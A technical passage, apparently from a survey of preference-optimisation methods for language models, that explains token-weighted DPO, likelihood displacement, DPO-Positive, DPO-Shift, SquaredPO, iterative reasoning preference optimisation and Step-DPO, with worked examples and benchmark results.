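Here s_w and s_l are the texts before the two tokens, and S is a score for choosing a token after a given text. TBPO-Q scores a token by the expected reward if the reference model writes the rest, while TBPO-A scores it by its advantage over the reference model's average choice. Because s_w and s_l differ, a term that depends only on the preceding text does not cancel. TBPO-Q estimates this term with a small added network, and TBPO-A estimates it from KL divergences.

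If m_t is the resulting margin at position t, the logistic version of the loss is proportional to the average of −log σ(m_t) over positions. Each position has its own gradient weight, σ(−m_t). Under DPO, a large margin from a few tokens shrinks the gradient for the whole pair, whereas TBPO keeps training the positions where the margin is still small. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the loss leads to the best choice at every token if the model is flexible enough and the position-by-position preferences hold.

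The Moon example shows how much the second condition assumes. At the fourth position, TBPO would compare "1969" with "in". TBPO ignores everything beyond the length of the shorter answer, so it would compare "1968" either with the marker that ends the chosen answer or with nothing. Nguyen and colleagues argue that each comparison takes the preceding text into account, but the compared words still play different roles.

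Another problem is that their formula for longer passages multiplies the probabilities at each position to get the chance that one passage beats another. Two equally good two-token passages therefore each get a 25% chance of beating the other, although one of them must win.

TBPO still averaged higher than the older methods on the six general tests. With Mistral-7B, TBPO-Q averaged 61.0, which was 1.3 points more than TIS-DPO, the best older method. With Llama-3-8B, TBPO-A averaged 70.5, which was 2.6 points more than TDPO, the best older method on that model. The largest gains over DPO included about 4 to 5 points on GSM8K. The two versions of TBPO scored within 0.3 points of each other, so the choice between them makes little difference.

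### Would people pick the same tokens?

None of these papers compares its weights with words that human annotators marked as decisive. The closest check is by Liu and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to list the words that made an answer harmless. Within each answer, TIS-DPO's weights placed those words at the 88th percentile on average when the weights came from two DPO models, the 78th with two fine-tuned models and the 69th with two instructions. Random weights would give about the 50th, so TIS-DPO's weights agree with GPT-4 to some extent.

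But GPT-4's list is a doubtful standard, because the example answer in its instructions includes "use" and "any" among the words that make a refusal harmless. The average weights reported alongside the percentiles are also hard to interpret. The average for the two-instruction version is 0.515, which is below the formula's minimum of 0.61 for any token in a chosen answer. The check also covers only harmlessness, where a few words can plausibly decide whether an answer is harmless.

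Dutulescu and colleagues give three examples. In one, the prompt asks for bare JSON and the rejected answer wraps it in a code block. The marker that opens the block gets a large weight and the one that closes it gets a small one, which fits the idea that the mistake lies in starting the block. In another, about chemical oxides, the word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. A reader would probably agree with these weights, but we cannot tell from three selected examples how often the weights are wrong.

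## DPO-Positive: keeping the preferred answer's probability from falling

Weighting tokens changes which parts of an answer DPO pushes up or down, but the loss can still improve while the chosen answer becomes less likely. This is called likelihood displacement. It happened in outcome B of the worked pair, where the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 10 and the rejected answer's fell by 30, giving the same loss as outcome A.

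Real runs can look like B. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. Between the first and the thousandth pass, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected answers fell about three times as far, from −259 to −437, as in B. Nobody trains for a thousand passes in practice, but *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that the chosen answers' log-probability fell on held-out UltraFeedback pairs after a single pass with Llama-3-8B.

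### Why similar answers fall together

Both answers share one set of parameters, so pushing one down also moves the other. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. One small DPO step changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The first term is the direct effect of raising the chosen answer's probability, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's. The chosen answer's probability therefore falls whenever the overlap g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖².

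A right and a wrong solution to the same sum can easily overlap this much. Suppose both work out 25 × 2 = 50, then one writes 17 + 50 = 67 and the other 17 + 50 = 77, and both end with the same words. As in the Moon example, the text before the mistake cancels, but the closing words don't, because they follow slightly different contexts. If the model gives each closing word a probability of 95% after the right sum and 80% after the wrong one, DPO pushes the word's score up with a strength of 0.05 in the right solution and down with a strength of 0.20 in the wrong one. The downward push is stronger, so if the network represents the two contexts almost identically, the closing words become less likely in both solutions.

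Pairs can also interfere with one another. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one training step on a single pair made the chosen answer more likely, along with another answer of similar meaning. One step on a whole dataset, however, made many chosen answers less likely. They attribute this drop to related answers influencing one another, an effect that their theorem about DPO's updates leaves out.

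### One prompt with one-token answers

Displacement can occur even when DPO trains on a single prompt. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used prompts containing a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

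| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
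| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". When the chosen and rejected tokens were close in meaning, probability moved to tokens of opposite meaning. Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO instead of DPO.

This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It has a vector for each token, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with a hidden state, which summarises the text so far. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

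Suppose the token vectors had one dimension, for negation, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is −1, so training the model to prefer "No" moves the hidden state away from negation. If the three tokens start at 85%, 10% and 5%, moving the hidden state by −2 changes them to 24%, 0.4% and 76%. "No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the DPO loss has improved, but the model usually answers "Yes". Real vectors have many more dimensions. For a simplified model whose hidden states are free parameters, Razin and colleagues prove that the other tokens that gain most are those whose vectors best match the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens' vectors.

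### A refusal test that backfired

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests and used DPO to make them refuse more. For each harmful prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, using the PairRM judge to break ties.

After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on test prompts were similar. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so DPO was mostly lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drops.

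To find risky pairs before training, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden states along the chosen answer and H_l the sum along the rejected one. The score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The score has the same form as the condition above, but with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the chosen answer's probability will fall. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no training. Raw scores tend to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so the version used for filtering divides by length.

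They then ran DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. In the refusal test, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the drop returned when they kept more. The filter therefore discards at least 85% of this data, which would be expensive if the pairs came from human annotators. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers, a fix that other groups use for reasoning data, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.

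### The penalty in DPO-Positive

Arka Pal and colleagues had already proposed a change to the loss in February 2024, along with a family of models called Smaug. DPO-Positive, or DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model:

**L_DPOP = −log σ(m − λβ · max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π(y_w|x))))**

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) gives its range in the original work as 5 to 500. (*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the abbreviation DPOP for a different loss, which penalises an answer generated by the reference model.)

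In outcome A the chosen answer gained 2 points, so the penalty is 0 and the loss stays at 0.127. In outcome B it lost 10 points, so with λ = 5 and β = 0.1 the penalty is 5. This lowers the margin from 2 to −3 and raises the loss to 3.05.

While the chosen answer is below its reference probability, the expression inside σ equals β[(1 + λ) times the chosen log-ratio − the rejected log-ratio]. The upward push on the chosen answer, relative to the downward push on the rejected one, is therefore 1 + λ times as strong as in standard DPO. At λ = 5 it is six times as strong, and the chosen answer's probability rises unless the overlap g_w · g_l is more than six times ‖g_w‖². Once that probability is back above its reference value, the loss is standard DPO again.

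Pal and colleagues designed the penalty for pairs with a small edit distance, where the two answers differ by only a few words. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), their starting point was that DPO could lose accuracy on such pairs. Razin and colleagues agree that small edit distances can lower the preferred answer's probability in controlled settings, but they found that edit distance did not predict this in UltraFeedback. When they ranked the pairs by edit distance and divided them into groups, the preferred answers became more likely in almost every group.

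Part of the reason may be that very similar answers can also be harmless. Yang and colleagues found an UltraFeedback pair in which both answers are "Female." Identical answers give no training signal, so this pair cannot cause displacement. Displacement is a risk when the answers differ but the model represents them similarly.

### What the penalty leaves open

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object that DPO-Positive can still reach its lowest loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero. In outcome B, the loss would return to 0.127 if the rejected answer's log-probability fell to −140 while the chosen one's stayed at −60. The penalty discourages displacement but does not rule it out. In their small test with four prompts and four possible answers to each, DPO-Positive stopped the chosen answers' probabilities from falling but hardly raised them, and answers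 outside the training pairs could still gain probability.

The penalty worked better on a real model. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 passes on 1% of UltraFeedback, with λ = 5. DPO made both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely, while DPO-Positive made the chosen answers more likely. The KL divergence from the reference model was 372 for DPO and 240 for DPO-Positive.

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO (BDPO), which replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with an average of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. With equal weights, this average cannot fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected answer's probability adds at most β log 2 to the margin, or 0.07 at β = 0.1. Any further improvement must come from raising the chosen answer's probability. They prove that, for a dataset with a single pair, the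 chosen answer keeps at least half its reference probability if the loss falls at every step.

They compared the methods on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with checkable instructions, and on GSM8K.

| | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

DPO-Positive scored 1 to 2 points higher than DPO on the small model and slightly lower on the larger one. Each score comes from a single run, using the learning rate and number of passes that worked best for that method. Chance would produce differences of this size, so the test does not show that preventing displacement improves the answers. DPO-Positive's ranking in a test of 20 losses, covered later, is better evidence.

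### DPO-Shift

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a constant f, slightly below 1:

L = −log σ(β [log-ratio of y_w − f · log-ratio of y_l])

This is the same as giving every rejected token a weight of f, as in the uniform-weight test of GAW-PO. Under DPO, lowering both answers' log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. With f = 0.95, lowering both by 1 reduces the margin by 0.05β. With f = 1.05, it would increase the margin by the same amount, so the model could improve its loss indefinitely by making both answers less likely. Yang and colleagues tried 1.05 on Llama-3-8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

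A smaller f does more to keep the chosen answers' probability from falling, but it lowers preference accuracy. At f = 0.95, accuracy was almost the same as DPO's, and the perplexity of the chosen test answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Lower perplexity means the model gives those answers higher probability.

Answer quality improved less clearly. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of f, some of which changed during training. Seven beat DPO on MT-Bench with Llama-3-8B, and three did with Qwen2-7B. DPO-Shift won more consistently in a separate comparison, but the judge there also had to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer. This favours a method that keeps such answers likely.

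### The squared f-divergence loss

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the KL penalty. Let t be an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of t log t over the reference model's answers, and an f-divergence replaces t log t with another function f(t).

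They prove that minimising the DPO loss also solves a second problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, so the loss does not determine which of the two problems is being solved. The penalty depends on t log t, where t is the ratio of an answer's probability to its reference probability. This function is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1. In the second problem, if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best model gives every answer in the data at most 37% of its reference probability.

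Pipano and colleagues address this with the function (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1. Their loss, SquaredPO, replaces each log-ratio log t in the margin with (log t)/t. They explain that when the chosen answer becomes less likely, t shrinks, which in effect raises β for that answer and pushes its probability back up.

The formula suggests a different explanation, because the effective β also rises for the rejected answer, and rises more if that answer has fallen further. The worked pair shows the result, with β = 0.1 throughout:

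| | Effective margin, A | Effective margin, B | Loss, A | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 2 | −3 | 0.127 | 3.05 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 1.91 | 1.85 | 0.138 | 0.146 |
| BDPO, equal weights | 0.27 | −0.93 | 0.568 | 1.263 |
| SquaredPO | Over 100 million | Over 10 trillion | 0 | 0 |

SquaredPO does not penalise outcome B, but training would probably stop long before reaching it. If the chosen answer stays fixed, the rejected one has to fall by only 2.2 points to produce a margin of 2, compared with 20 under DPO. The gradient then shrinks quickly. The chosen answer's term is highest when its probability is e times its reference probability, so the loss does not reward raising it further.

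The experiments fit this reading. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with β = 0.01. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first pass kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of the starting model:

| Win rate (%) | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 4 passes |
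|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.8 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| SquaredPO | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse, but a model that had learned nothing would also win about half its comparisons. The result shows that overtraining harms SquaredPO less than DPO, but not that SquaredPO learns preferences better. After one pass, DPO was also level or slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, although Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune their own method.

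### When displacement does no harm

If the SFT model has learned to reproduce the chosen answers, they are in effect samples from the reference model. The average log-ratio over such samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative for any model that differs from the reference. Preference training therefore cannot change the SFT model without making the chosen answers less likely on average. DPO-Positive penalises even this unavoidable fall, which may explain why it keeps the model closer to the reference.

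A large fall in the preferred answer's probability can be harmless. The biggest drop in the one-token tests was Llama-3-8B's "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, and the tokens that gained most were "yes" and versions of "Yes" with a space in front. In the summary experiment, many chosen answers were already less likely after one pass through the training data, when DPO's win rate was at its highest. The win rate fell with further training, as the same answers became even less likely.

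Whether displacement is harmful depends on which answers gain the lost probability, and this can't be determined from the chosen answer's log-probability alone. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one. They suggest that it is often benign in general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable, but consider almost any displacement harmful in mathematics, where few answers are correct. Their view of mathematics seems too strong, since a correct solution can lose probability to the same solution in other words. Sampling from the model during training and checking its final answers would distinguish harmful displacement from benign.

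## Iterative reasoning preference optimisation: pairing right and wrong solutions

A program can check the final answer to an arithmetic problem, so a model can produce its own preference pairs for mathematics without a judge. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) paired a model's correct solutions with its wrong ones to improve its chain of thought, the written reasoning before the final answer. Their method, iterative RPO, also adds a term to the DPO loss to counter likelihood displacement.

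### One round of training

Iterative RPO needs a chat model, M_0, and a set of problems with known answers. Each round takes the current model, M_t, through four steps:

1. Sample N solutions to each problem from M_t.
2. Mark a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one, and as wrong otherwise.
3. Pair correct solutions with wrong ones, up to K pairs per problem, reusing solutions if one list is shorter.
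4. Freeze M_t as the reference model and train a copy of it on the pairs. The result is M_(t+1).

M_t therefore generates the solutions, supplies the starting parameters and serves as the reference. As in SPIN, the KL penalty limits only how far the model moves in one round. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) tested the effect of updating the reference in a similar loop for models that can run code while solving a problem. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 83.9% on GSM8K when the reference was updated each round and 79.9% when it stayed fixed.

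For GSM8K, Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems and formed up to 10 pairs per problem, which gave 55,000–60,000 pairs per round. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct solutions for each problem, so that problems the model never solved could still contribute. Each round trained only on its own pairs.

### The extra term in the loss

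The loss for each pair is

**L = −log σ(m) − α log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|**

where |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen solution. The second term is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same loss that SFT uses, and α sets its weight. Pang and colleagues tried values of α from 0.25 to 2 and chose 1.

Suppose the chosen answer in the worked pair has 50 tokens. With α = 1, the two outcomes no longer have the same loss:

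| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO term | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| NLL term | 1.000 | 0.960 | 1.200 |
| Total | 1.693 | 1.087 | 1.327 |

Outcome A is now better, but B still has a lower loss than the starting point. The term discourages displacement but does not rule it out, and it penalises B much less than DPO-Positive does.

The NLL term has its main effect later in training, when it supplies most of the upward push on pairs the model has already learned. DPO pushes up each token of the chosen answer with a strength of β · σ(−m), which is 0.05 at the start and 0.012 at a margin of 2. The NLL term adds α/|y_w|, or 0.02, at every margin. It continues to push after the chosen answer regains its reference probability, which is when DPO-Positive's extra push stops.

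Correct solutions should become more likely because they are samples from the reference model, and an ideal update could remove the wrong solutions while keeping the correct ones in the same proportions relative to each other. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, each correct solution would become 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as likely. The model can therefore improve without a large fall like the one in outcome B.

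*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) justifies the term differently, on the grounds that the chosen answer may be so unlike the model's own writing that raising its probability teaches the model little. That cannot be the main reason here, because the model wrote nearly all the chosen solutions itself.

### Results with Llama-2-70B-Chat

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. They trained a separate series of models for each of three datasets, GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, the last of which is a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the majority-vote columns, the model answers each question 32 times and the most common final answer counts.

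| Accuracy (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Start, majority vote | Last round, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 | 70.7 | 88.7 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – | 18.8 | 29.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – | 82.9 | 87.9 |

The rise in GSM8K accuracy from 55.6% to 88.7% comes from both training and voting. Voting also helps the model before this training, so training adds 26 points when both models give single answers and 18 points when both use voting.

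MetaMath (82.3%) and WizardMath (81.6%) had reached similar GSM8K scores by fine-tuning Llama-2-70B on extra problems. Iterative RPO used only the original training problems.

### What each part of the loss contributes

To separate the effects of the two loss terms, Pang and colleagues trained models on the first round's data with SFT alone, DPO alone, and DPO after SFT. SFT used only the chosen solutions, which on GSM8K makes it the same as one round of STaR, an earlier method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions.

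| Accuracy (%) | Start | SFT on chosen solutions | DPO | SFT, then DPO | Both terms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 73.1 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 84.8 |

The evidence for combining the terms is strongest on GSM8K, where the combined loss beat the best alternative, SFT alone, by 7.9 points. On MATH, SFT alone achieved most of the first round's gain and DPO alone achieved none, while on ARC-Challenge, DPO alone achieved most of it. On both MATH and ARC-Challenge, the combined loss led the best alternative by only about a point, which could be chance.

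The log-probabilities on GSM8K may explain why the DPO and SFT terms complement each other. With DPO alone, the chosen solutions became less likely during training. With SFT alone, both the chosen and rejected solutions became more likely, although SFT never trained on the rejected ones. With both terms, the chosen solutions became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

Repeating the loop also helped more than adding data. Training for one round on twice as many pairs raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, whereas a second round raised it to 78.0%.

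Pang and colleagues ran standard DPO for only one round, so their results do not show whether it would have caught up if given fresh pairs. A later study, which shares three of their authors, suggests that fresh pairs can replace the NLL term. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with DPO and frequently updated the model that wrote the solutions. Adding the NLL term gave no benefit, and the chosen solutions' log-probability did not fall much in their runs anyway. They also warn that dividing the term by length favours short solutions. At α = 1, each token has a weight of 0.02 in a 50-token solution and 0.005 in a 200-token solution.

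### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions. If a model guesses among four options, at least one of 30 samples will be correct more than 99.9% of the time, so the question almost always enters the training data with only lucky guesses as its chosen solutions. Pang and colleagues expected this noise and still saw gains on ARC-Challenge. This may be because a guessing model's correct and wrong solutions differ only by chance, so their effects partly cancel. Lanchantin and colleagues, however, removed multiple-choice questions from their training data because a model can be rewarded for picking an option without useful reasoning.

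Lucky answers also occur when the answer is a number. For *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts reviewed solutions whose final answers had passed an automatic check. They judged 28% to be false positives on problems that the model first answered correctly within 2 attempts, and 49% on problems where it took 5 to 8. Language-model judges found only about a quarter to a half as many.

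On harder problems, a larger share of correct answers are lucky, meaning that faulty reasoning happened to reach the right number. Suppose faulty reasoning does this 2% of the time. If the model reasons soundly on 60% of its attempts at a problem, about 1% of its correct answers are lucky. If it reasons soundly on only 2% of its attempts, about half are. Of the correct solutions that sampling adds to the training data, a larger share will therefore be lucky when the problems are hard.

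Some of these answers probably come from memory. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that jump to the correct result with no valid derivation. When they asked the model for the answer without any reasoning, its 64 most likely replies included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with such jumps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. *Building Math Agents* also describes models that ignored an error in their own code and then gave the right answer, and reports deleting those solutions before training.

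When a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, the solution paired with it is wrong too, so the pair does not act like one with a flipped label. The DPO term still favours the better final answer, but it may teach the model nothing about reasoning. The NLL term is riskier because it trains the model to reproduce the faulty solution word for word. These benchmarks cannot be used to detect the problem, because they also check only the final answer.

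The opposite error is also common. *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps, and the DPO term lowers the probability of those steps too.

### Why the gains shrink

GSM8K accuracy rose by 17.5 points in the first round, then by 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points in the next three. The test has 1,319 problems, so the last gain is smaller than the sampling error of about 1 point.

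A problem that the model always gets right produces no pairs. One that it always gets wrong produces pairs only if a human-written solution can serve as the correct one, as on GSM8K. With 30 samples, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has only a 26% chance of yielding a correct solution, and one that it solves 99% of the time has the same chance of yielding a wrong one. As the model improves, more problems become too easy to be useful. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in the last two rounds, hoping to get enough wrong solutions.

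New problems seem to delay the plateau. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, ran a similar loop with the DPO loss. Llama-3.1-8B trained on new problems each round and improved on MATH in all five rounds, from 55.0% to 57.8%. Mathstral-7B, which reused the same problems, peaked at 68.6% in the second round and slipped to 68.2% in the third. The two runs used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

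Jiao and colleagues also show that the loop can work without an answer key. In these rounds, they treated the most common final answer among the model's own samples as correct. For programming problems, they generated test cases in a similar way. Only 63% of the first tests agreed with a known correct program, yet training on them gave slightly better results than training on the dataset's own tests (17.4% against 16.9% on the APPS benchmark). There were about twice as many generated tests as dataset tests, and when Jiao and colleagues cut them to the same number, the score fell to 14.8%.

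More rounds can also reduce accuracy. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 16 samples per problem, its average on five mathematics tests fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. They attribute the drop to a growing share of solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Their alternative samples only two solutions per problem. If both are wrong, the model sees its failed attempt and the known answer and writes a correction, which is paired with the failed attempt. The pair is kept only if the model reaches the same answer from the corrected reasoning alone. This method reached 22.2% after four rounds with about a fifth of the computation, but on Qwen3-4B it only matched the 16-sample version.

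A model can get worse in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that over repeated rounds, a model's solutions became less varied and its gains shifted towards easier problems. However, repeated DPO improved transfer from GSM8K to the algebra problems in MATH, while repeated SFT reduced it.

### The move to reinforcement learning

The 2024 scores are now out of date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists GSM8K and MATH among the saturated benchmarks, meaning the best models score above 90%. Even small models have overtaken the 70-billion-parameter model of 2024. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 84.6% on a 500-problem subset of MATH before Rao and colleagues trained it further. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) places models from different years on one scale for mathematics, with Llama-2-70B-Chat at −3.2, the original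 GPT-4 at −1.9 and Qwen3.5, an open model from early 2026, above 1.5.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has since replaced iterative RPO for much of the training it was designed for. It uses the same check on final answers but does not form pairs. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of solutions to each problem. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. Each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 solutions are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in a solution according to that score, with a limit on how far one update can go.

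If all the solutions in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every score is zero, so GRPO learns nothing from problems that are too easy or too hard. Iterative RPO has the same limitation, except when a human-written solution supplies the correct half of a pair for a hard problem. Unlike Iterative RPO, GRPO uses every solution in the group and samples new ones throughout training rather than once per round.

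Lanchantin and colleagues trace a shift from DPO to online reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Pang and colleagues used DPO, Tülu 3 applied online reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO on a large scale. A survey by Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, includes 8 papers from 2024 on reinforcement learning for reasoning and 20 from 2025. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) added reinforcement learning after DPO because DPO had been limited to a fixed dataset. Developers usually run DPO this way, but its loss does not require it, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO performed about as well as GRPO when the pairs were fresh enough.

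Reinforcement learning has not eliminated faulty reasoning. Using a language model as the judge, Ding and colleagues found flaws in 20–40% of the correct solutions from three models. When they trained one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO, its accuracy rose but the share of flawed solutions stayed near 30%. Giving flawed solutions the same reward as wrong ones slowed the early gains but led to higher final accuracy.

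## Step-DPO: training on the first wrong step

DPO trains the model to lower the probability of a whole rejected solution, including its correct steps. If only the last of ten equally long steps is wrong, 90% of the penalised tokens belong to correct steps.

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares single steps instead. It keeps the correct steps before the mistake as part of the prompt and trains the model to prefer a correct next step to the wrong one.

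### The loss

Let x′ be the prompt followed by the correct steps, s_l the wrong step that came next, and s_w a correct step that could replace it. The loss is

**L_Step-DPO = −log σ(β [log(π(s_w|x′) / π_ref(s_w|x′)) − log(π(s_l|x′) / π_ref(s_l|x′))])**

This is the DPO loss with a longer prompt and shorter answers. The correct steps are part of the prompt, so the loss does not directly raise or lower their probability, and everything after the mistake is left out. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) object that Step-DPO is therefore closer to a way of constructing data than to a new loss, which seems right.

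In an example from Lai and colleagues, the model must find the smallest positive x such that x + 4609 and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The table assumes that the chosen solution in the DPO pair is worded differently, so no steps cancel.

| Step | What the model wrote | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 4609 ≡ 2104 (mod 12) | Pushes down | In the prompt |
| 2 | x ≡ 2104 − 4609 (mod 12) | Pushes down | In the prompt |
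| 3 | 2104 − 4609 = −2505 | Pushes down | In the prompt |
| 4 | Add 12 until positive: −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30 | Pushes down | Pushes down |
| 5 | x ≡ 30 (mod 12) | Pushes down | Ignores |
| 6 | x = 6 | Pushes down | Ignores |

The mistake is in step 4, where the sum should be 15. Steps 5 and 6 follow correctly from the wrong number. In the chosen step, −2505 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of −9, and adding 12 gives 3, the right answer.

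Suppose training raises the chosen step's log-probability from −15 to −13 and lowers the rejected step's from −12 to −15. At β = 0.4, the value Lai and colleagues used for most models, the margin is 0.4 × (2 + 3) = 2 and the loss is 0.127.

Step-DPO identifies the wrong step but not the error inside it. If a step uses a sound method, such as repeatedly adding 12, and only the number 30 is wrong, training still lowers the probability of the whole step. Weights on individual tokens are meant to address this.

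### Making the pairs

Lai and colleagues built their dataset in three stages:

1. Sample solutions from the reference model to problems with known answers, and keep those that end in a wrong answer. The prompt finishes with "Step 1:", so the model numbers its steps.
2. Have GPT-4 or a person check the steps in order until the first mistake. That step becomes the rejected one.
3. Sample several continuations from the correct steps before the mistake, and keep those that reach the known answer. The first step of such a continuation becomes the chosen one.

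A continuation can reach the right answer by luck, so GPT-4 or a person may also have to check the chosen step. The final dataset has about 10,000 pairs.

The chosen steps come from the model itself because, according to Lai and colleagues, steps written by people or by GPT-4 are too unlikely under the model for training to raise their probability effectively. One possible reason is that the loss rewards changes relative to the reference model. Raising a step's log-probability from −100 to −95 therefore counts as much as raising it from −10 to −5, even though the model will still almost never write a step at −95.

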